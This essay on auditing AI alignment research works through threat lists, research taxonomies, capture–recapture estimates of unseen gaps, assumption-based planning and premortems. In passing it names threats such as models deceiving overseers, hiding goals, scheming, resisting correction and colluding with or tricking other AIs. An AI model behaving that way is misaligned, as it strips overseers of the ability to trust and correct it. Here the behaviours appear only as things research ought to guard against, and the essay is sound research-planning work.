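### From a risk to the research that would reduce it

A list of threats becomes a coverage audit only when someone connects each threat to research, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative has not finished that step. Its *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) collected 831 measures against AI risks from 13 documents. Many of the measures were listed without the risk they would reduce. The largest group was testing and auditing, with 127 measures, while few measures aimed to align models with human goals.

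*Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) presents a website that shows the risks, real incidents and laws for each subdomain side by side. Readers have to work out the connections themselves, and Michaels is still exploring how to match risks to measures. Even once they are matched, an auditor of alignment research would have to work out what research each measure needs, because many of the measures are things an organisation does, such as disclosing risks. For example, an outside audit of a model is of little use if nobody knows how to detect hidden goals.

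The measures also came only from published frameworks. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) adds measures that people have taken after real AI incidents. This is a good correction for harms that have already happened, but it can't supply tested responses to an unprecedented catastrophe.

A shared list does allow comparisons that plans rarely permit. For CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, researchers at Georgetown University and MIT used a language model to sort more than 950 laws, standards and similar documents into the 24 subdomains. The least covered were AI welfare, multi-agent risks, and the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort. Multi-agent risks are also scarce in risk frameworks, and the Shallow Review found little technical research on them.

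The comparison has limits. The current version, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, covers more than 1,000 documents, but most are American. The researchers also found that the language model misapplied the subdomain "governance failure", so the Initiative warns against relying on the finding that this subdomain is among the most covered.

### Research that answers no particular threat

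Nanda's *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, an early overview that he now calls extremely out of date, divides alignment work into five types. Only one starts from a specific threat. The other four are designing a safe AGI, doing work that seems useful in many scenarios, clarifying confused concepts, and building up the field.

Nanda gives interpretability as an example of work that seems useful in many scenarios. It might reveal a misaligned model before release, help rival developers to cooperate, or produce examples of misalignment to study. An auditor who looks at one threat at a time could easily undervalue such work. Suppose there are ten threats, each with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. A specialised agenda cuts the chance from one threat by a tenth, which lowers the expected number of catastrophes by 0.005. A general agenda cuts the chance from each of the ten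 by a fiftieth, which lowers the expected number by 0.01. The general agenda's total effect is twice as large, but its effect on any single threat is so small that the auditor might not list the agenda under any of them.

Audits based on threat models may also miss the need for a new kind of AI. LawZero's Scientist AI is meant to have little agency, so its designers hope to avoid the problem of AIs that seek resources and protect themselves. Now that the design exists, an auditor can credit it under that problem. But an auditor who had only the problem would more naturally ask for ways to restrain agents than for a useful AI that isn't an agent.

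### Harms with no single cause

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the MIT work, includes an example from research on driving models. Some models had learned American conventions for giving way to emergency vehicles, and others had learned Indian ones. All were supposed to clear a path, but together they blocked it in 77.5% of scenarios. A developer who tested American models only with one another would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

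A threat list can include this kind of harm, as MIT's does in one of its 24 subdomains. Combinations of risks are harder to include. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture interactions between risks, and the 24 subdomains form 276 pairs and 2,024 groups of three. Gradual disempowerment, for instance, could involve competition between companies, people's reliance on AI and weak institutions all at once. If a separate team worked on each, an auditor might report that all three were covered even if nobody studied how they reinforce one another.

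### Threats that nobody has described

The repository grew from about 770 risks in August 2024 to more than 1,700 in December 2025, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). Different frameworks often describe the same risk, so this growth is weaker evidence of missing threats than it seems. The nine frameworks added in December 2025 contributed about 200 new categories but no new subdomain. Either the 24 subdomains are nearly complete, or they are so broad that almost any risk would fit.

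Emergent misalignment suggests that the breadth of the headings is at least part of the explanation. An auditor can now put it under goals that generalise badly, a heading already on Dalrymple's list in 2023. But hardly anyone would have predicted from that heading that misbehaviour on one narrow task would spread to other tasks. Researchers learned this from experiments, and the 2025 review lists 17 outputs on it.

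A solution to one threat can also create another. To make a rescue fair, Dalrymple proposed that everyone's representatives negotiate over what the AI should do. If they failed to agree, a randomly chosen person would decide. A commenter objected that a few fanatics might want the AI to torture everyone they consider a heretic. Other people would then have to make large concessions to avoid the risk that a fanatic was chosen. An auditor could record progress on fairness without noticing this danger, because it arises only from the proposed solution.

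### Do threats outlast plans?

Defenders of threat lists can reply that a threat stays relevant when a plan fails. If the developer in the toy plan lost its six-month lead, it might have to rewrite all three steps, but its models could still deceive their overseers. Dalrymple's list has lasted well. Arb Research used it in 2024 and 2025, mostly for agendas unrelated to Safeguarded AI. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, had reason to reverse the order of its steps within a month of publishing *AI 2040*.

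The reply is strongest for threats that come from the way AI systems learn. Goals could generalise badly whether a company, a national project or an international body trained the system. The reply is weaker for the three problems about a rescue, which would mostly disappear if nobody planned to use powerful AI for a rescue. Without those three, ten of the 13 problems would remain, including every problem with more than four agendas. The largest gaps are now one problem with no agendas and another with only one. They would be replaced by three problems with three agendas each.

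Threats stay relevant over time partly because they imply so little about what to do. The threat of badly generalising goals, for example, is a reason to fund any of the 29 agendas, under any plan. But a developer with six months left needs to know which agendas could produce something usable in that time, and can't work that out from the threat alone.

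## Can the three kinds of audit be combined to find what each one misses?

A funder can have an auditor check the same research against a plan, a list of research areas and a list of threats, and see where the answers differ. The comparison below covers debate, agent foundations, theory for several AIs, guaranteed-safe AI, whole brain emulation (copying a human brain into a computer) and methods for judging conceptual research written by AIs.

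### Six items on three lists

The plan is Greenblatt and Larsen's alignment roadmap, which is for a company with a lead of months. The research areas are the agendas in the 2025 Shallow Review, and the threats are Dalrymple's 13 core problems. Each item gets one of four verdicts:

- *Gap*: the item has an entry on the list, but too little work exists. On the roadmap, this means that a step depends on the item and the planners expect it to be a bottleneck. On the other two lists, it means a count below the average, which is about 10.4 outputs for an area and 9.8 agendas for a problem.
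- *Covered*: the item has an entry and doesn't meet the test for a gap.
- *Set aside*: the planners name the item and explain why they don't rely on it.
- *No place*: nothing on the list corresponds to the item, so the auditor's report would be the same if everyone stopped working on it.

The verdicts are the author's own application of these rules. The people who wrote the three lists did not rate the items this way.

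| Item | Roadmap | Research areas | Threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Covered | Gap (6 outputs) | Covered (26 agendas) |
| Agent foundations | No place | Gap (10 outputs) | Gap (6 agendas) |
| Theory for several AIs | No place | Covered (12 outputs) | No place |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | No place | Gap (5 outputs) | Gap (0 agendas) |
| Whole brain emulation | Set aside | No place | No place |
| Judging AI-written conceptual research | Gap | No place | Covered (26 agendas) |

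An auditor with only the list of areas would report three gaps. Using all three lists would add a fourth, the lack of ways to judge conceptual research written by AI. Greenblatt and Larsen worry that the ability to do open-ended research that is hard to check, such as philosophy, will be the bottleneck for the handoff. The Shallow Review has no heading for ways to judge such work. On Dalrymple's list, this problem fits best under a superintelligence fooling its supervisors, which 26 agendas address. But an AI can write convincing and mistaken research without trying to fool anyone, so the high count is little evidence that the agendas cover this problem.

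The verdicts on agent foundations differ because of time. It has ten outputs, which is just below average. The closest of Dalrymple's problems, that an AI with a goal has reasons to resist correction, has six agendas, which is further below average. The roadmap has no step for agent foundations because a company with a few months can't wait for new theory. A funder can settle the disagreement by weighting each plan by its odds, as in the earlier example of a slow and a quick agenda.

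Guaranteed-safe AI has the same verdicts, but the case for calling it a gap is weaker because its zero is for a problem that exists only if someone plans a rescue by AI. Its five outputs may also be a poor measure of effort, since the Shallow Review estimates that 10 to 100 people work on it.

An audit against the roadmap marks debate as covered because Greenblatt and Larsen want better oversight methods but don't depend on debate. An audit against AISI's debate sketch would mark it as a gap, and the auditor could name the missing pieces, such as an exploration guarantee. The low count of outputs is less informative, because adding the five works on debate listed under another heading could bring the total to 11, just above the average, and change the count-based verdict to covered.

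Nobody using these three lists would report a gap in theory for several AIs or in whole brain emulation. Theory for several AIs came close to being reported, because two fewer outputs would have put it below the average. Greenblatt and Larsen do discuss whether AIs would share values or make deals with each other, since this affects how a scheming AI would behave, but they attach no research to the question. Using MIT's 24 subdomains as the threat list would have produced a gap, because they include risks from interactions between AIs, which few frameworks, laws or technical papers address.

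Whole brain emulation may deserve its low ranking, because it isn't alignment research and would take years. But Greenblatt and Larsen don't know how a company would work out whether emulation was promising enough to justify a huge investment, and they think early work should answer this. A small study of that question would take few resources, but none of the three lists gives an auditor a reason to ask for one.

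### Estimating the gaps that nobody found

Engineers who score a safety case by the defeaters they have eliminated can count only the defeaters somebody has thought of. The overlap between two audits gives a rough estimate of how many others there are. This method, called capture–recapture, comes from biology. Biologists catch, mark and release some animals, then catch a second sample and count how many are already marked. If most are, the population is probably small.

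Suppose one auditor finds 20 gaps, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first auditor's gaps. If that auditor finds half of all gaps, the 15 must be half of the total, which is therefore 30. In general, if the auditors find *n*₁ and *n*₂ gaps and *m* of them are the same, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together the auditors have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different gaps, so about 5 remain unseen.

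This works only if the two searches are independent and every gap is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 60 gaps, but both auditors assume short timelines, which hides 30 of them. If independent searches of the other 30 find 20 and 15 gaps, about 10 will be on both lists. The auditors would then estimate 30 gaps in total and expect 5 unseen ones, when there were 35. If they had searched all 60 and found the same numbers, only about 5 gaps would have been on both lists, and the estimate would have been 60.

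Health statistics have the same problem. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) gives the example of hepatitis A. People who test positive are more likely to go to hospital, so a list of positive tests and a list of hospital patients overlap too much, and the estimated number of cases is too low. Even separate searches can produce dependent lists if some cases are easier for both to find. But according to *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019), this bias disappears if the cases vary in difficulty for only one of two independent searches. An auditor should therefore look for a partner who finds different problems easy to spot.

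The six items illustrate the danger, although the numbers are far too small for a real estimate. The list of areas produced three gaps, and the list of threats produced two of the same three. The formula gives 3 × 2 / 2 = 3, which implies that the two lists missed no gaps, but the roadmap revealed a fourth. The first two lists agreed partly because both sets of counts came from the Shallow Review.

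*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested several versions of the method on inspections of eight requirements documents by software professionals at NASA. The researchers knew how many mistakes each document contained, and the estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough to rely on. With four or five, the best versions allowed for some mistakes being harder to find than others, and their typical error was between 5% and 16%.

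In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that the method underestimates the number of faults, and they improved it with a correction based on experience. Auditors of alignment research can't use that correction, because nobody has ever known the true number of gaps in the field.

The closest real comparison to two coverage audits comes from a London clinic that monitors patients on the blood thinner warfarin. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, had two groups of five staff look for risks in the service, each using a different method. One group found 61 risks and the other found 72. Less than half of each list matched the other, even counting partial matches as halves. A version of the formula gave a total of 190, which means about 80 risks were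 on neither list.

Even 190 was probably too low, because both groups worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks, which covered only what the clinic controlled directly. Both largely missed the risks that arose when patients moved between services, which earlier investigations had strongly indicated were the most serious. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinic takes blood. In the same way, two auditors who share a plan can both miss what it leaves out.

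The researchers also had trouble deciding which risks matched, and at first agreed only moderately. Auditors of research would have similar arguments, such as whether one auditor's "theory for several AIs" is the same gap as the other's "collusion between debaters". If strict matching reduced the overlap in the first example from 10 gaps to 5, the estimate would rise from 30 to 60. It is safest to treat the result as a minimum and publish the matches with it.

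### Negating the plan's assumptions

To find gaps that a shared assumption hides, an auditor can suppose that the assumption is false. RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for this while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe five steps:

1. List the plan's important assumptions. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it.
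2. Work out which of them could plausibly fail within the period of the plan.
3. For each of these, choose signposts, which are events that would show it becoming more or less likely to fail.
4. Choose actions that would help to prevent the failure, or to bring it about if it would be welcome.
5. Imagine a world in which the assumption has failed, make a new plan for that world, and pick out what the organisation should do now to prepare.

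The RAND team applied this to a draft of the Army's future doctrine. They read the documents, interviewed the people who wrote them and agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 stated in the documents and eight unstated. Among the examples the team printed, only the unstated ones were arguably important. An auditor who negates only planners' written assumptions could therefore miss the most important ones.

To find out what might change, the team asked 16 experts to imagine they had been asleep for 30 years. The experts had to work out the Army's new role, and could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. Their questions showed which changes they thought would matter. An auditor could ask security researchers or economists to imagine waking in 2040 and choose ten questions to ask before deciding what safety research had been worth doing.

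At a three-day workshop, the team took four of the assumptions and, for each, described a world in which it had failed. One assumption was that American long-range weapons would remain effective. When participants supposed that these weapons had stopped working, they called for research on how an enemy might counter precision guidance and stealth, and on how to defeat those countermeasures. Dewar and colleagues admit that this recommendation looks somewhat obvious, but the exercise showed how much of the doctrine depended on the assumption.

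Applied to the toy plan, the method adds at least one line of research for each assumption:

| If this is false | Research then needed | Signpost |
|---|---|---|
| A careful developer leads | Safety methods cheap enough for a careless developer to adopt | The leading company drops a safety commitment |
| The lead is six months | Tests that take days, or theory that takes years | A rival catches up, or governments agree to slow down |
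| Models' reasoning stays readable | Tools for finding a model's intentions in its internal activity | Monitors learn less from each new model's reasoning |

A plan with *M* vulnerable assumptions has 2ᴹ − 1 combinations in which at least one fails. Dickens found eight conditions in Google DeepMind's plan, which gives 255 combinations. Dewar and colleagues recommend negating one assumption at a time, which would give eight cases here, and adding a combination only if it clearly needs special attention. They also warn against discarding unlikely failures too early, because the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe once seemed unlikely.

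Auditors can use signposts to decide when to return to a gap that isn't urgent yet. Dewar's later book *Assumption-Based Planning* gives the example of an outdoor dinner, where a forecast of evening rain is the signpost for moving it inside or postponing it. The oil company Shell used more elaborate signposts. Its planners worried that reform in the Soviet Union would bring cheap gas to Europe, so they identified possible reformers to watch for, including Mikhail Gorbachev.

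The method failed when RAND applied it to an early draft of the Army's modernisation plan. The draft ranked everything the Army might want to buy without considering cost, so it contained no difficult choices and its assumptions were too general to be useful. A taxonomy of research areas is likely to have the same problem because it can include everything. An auditor has much more to negate in a plan that commits to one route.

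RAND's evidence that the method works is weak. Dewar and colleagues say that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method's value, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. They did not compare how many omissions planners found with and without it.

### Do premortems find more omissions?

Researchers have tested a simpler exercise, the premortem. A leader tells a team that its project has failed badly. Each person writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, and the team collects the reasons and improves the plan. People can raise doubts without seeming disloyal, because the leader has already declared the project a failure.

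In *The premortem*, Collins calls the academic literature on premortems thin. Its best-known result comes from a 1989 experiment, in which people who imagined that an event had already happened gave about 30% more reasons for it. In a 2007 article on the technique, the psychologist Gary Klein described this as a 30% improvement in *correctly* identifying reasons, but the experimenters did not assess the quality of the reasons. In a 2010 study, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. The premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing the plan's disadvantages did. Lower confidence might make an auditor more willing to look for omissions, but the study doesn't show that the auditor would find any.

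In a more relevant experiment from 2016, Gallop and Bischoff divided 101 experienced managers and engineers into teams and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Some teams brainstormed and the others held a premortem. Experts who didn't know which method a team had used then scored the results. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. They also did better at finding the serious surprises that people had missed in the real project the exercise was based on.

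This is the best evidence that any of the remedies here finds real omissions, because the experts knew what the original planners had overlooked. The result still needs repeating. In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a thesis on the same comparison, Gallop reports that the premortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests, so its advantage may not extend to every measure. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) note that few controlled, randomised experiments have tested ways to evaluate plans.

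An ordinary premortem could list steps that someone carried out badly, which would not help an auditor find missing steps. The auditor should therefore ask participants to assume that the developer completed every step of the plan and a catastrophe happened anyway. For the toy plan, someone might answer that the AIs were trustworthy at the handoff but their successors were not, or that a rival's AI tricked them into a bad agreement. Each answer points to research that has no step in the plan.

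### What to do with research that doesn't fit

In the warfarin clinic, one group did raise the risk that patients might not understand their treatment, which earlier work had identified as central. The risk didn't fit the structure of the exercise, so the group put it aside for later and then, through poor record-keeping, left it out of the results.

Potts and colleagues recommend writing down issues that seem out of scope and regularly reviewing whether the scope should change. An auditor of alignment research could do this with a register of unmapped research. Each entry would describe the research, why it matches no step, why the auditor set it aside, what would justify reopening it, and when to look at it again. For whole brain emulation, the auditor might write that it would take years, which is longer than the months the plan allows. An international slowdown, or evidence that no AI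 will be safe enough for a handoff, would justify reopening it.

A register also stops a planner's stated exclusions from disappearing when someone copies the steps into a spreadsheet. A funder can then read the reasons for each exclusion and disagree with them. But the register can't include research that nobody has thought of, so the auditor should add the results of the premortem and the negated assumptions.

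The auditor can also find entries by extending the plan past its last step and asking who has to act next and what they will need. For example, Redwood Research's proposal leaves the long-run decisions about values to people after the handoff. Those people would need a way to choose well between options that AIs had prepared and that people couldn't fully check. The roadmap has no step for research on how to do this.

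*AI 2040* tried something similar. In the discussion *AI 2040 Plan A*, one author explains that the team wanted to sketch concrete solutions instead of stopping at the handoff. Its rules for space settlers led readers to the problem of whether AIs would be good enough at philosophy. One case proves little, but readers can only criticise the parts of the future that a plan describes.

Auditors from other fields can help with all of this. Dewar and colleagues found that listing assumptions requires people who know the organisation well, while outsiders may be better at imagining how the world could change. So the planners could list the assumptions, and people who had no part in the plan could work out how each might fail. These outsiders would also make the capture–recapture estimate more believable, for the same reason that one plan from outside a group was worth more than several from inside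 it.

People in other industries already have the necessary skills. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists techniques such as scenario planning, horizon scanning and the probabilistic risk assessment that nuclear and aerospace engineers use, and describes them as not yet common in AI risk assessment.

### Is the extra search worth the cost?

The remedies above require only a limited search beyond the plan. A plan with eight vulnerable assumptions needs eight negations, one premortem and perhaps two extra steps. The auditor can then rank the results by their odds-weighted value, like any other research. A critic would have a strong objection if the auditor were told to think of everything. That search would have no end, since there is always another possible surprise, and no priorities, since the plan made some gaps more urgent than others.

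The extra gaps might also be unimportant. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety* reviews a hospital study in which staff found 102 risks and judged that their top 20 recommendations covered about 75% of the total estimated risk. If research gaps are similar, a funder could concentrate on a short list and ignore most of the rest. But the total includes only the risks that staff found, so a serious risk they missed would not be in it.

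The warfarin clinic provides some evidence that a second search can find important risks that the first missed. One group gave 12 of its risks the highest rating. The other group's list fully matched none of them, partly matched five and had nothing like the remaining seven, which included recording the wrong dose. Part of the difference may come from time, since the group that rated those 12 had six hours and the other had two.

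A simple model suggests how much effort to spend beyond the plan. Let *F* be the chance that an important assumption fails, and let *u* be the chance that work outside the plan turns out to be useful if that happens. Suppose that work on the plan pays off only if the assumptions hold, that work outside it pays off only if they fail, and that each doubling of effort on either adds the same amount of value. The best share of effort to spend outside the plan is then

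*x* = *Fu* / (*Fu* + 1 − *F*).

If *F* is 30% and *u* is 25%, the share is 0.075 / 0.775, or about 10%, which is one week of a ten-week audit. The share is 20% if *F* is 50%, and about 3% if *F* is 10%. A funder could divide grants in the same way. *F* and *u* will be guesses, and because of the assumption about doubling, the formula never gives zero unless *F* or *u* is zero. The formula also leaves out research that helps whether or not the plan works, which a funder should support first.

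The auditor can stop before using up this share if two outsiders in a row add nothing that a funder would choose over the weakest gap already on the list. Neither outsider should see the other's results, or the second may repeat the first and make the search look finished. If a signpost later shows that an assumption is failing, *F* has gone up, and the auditor should recalculate the share and reopen the register entries that depend on that assumption.
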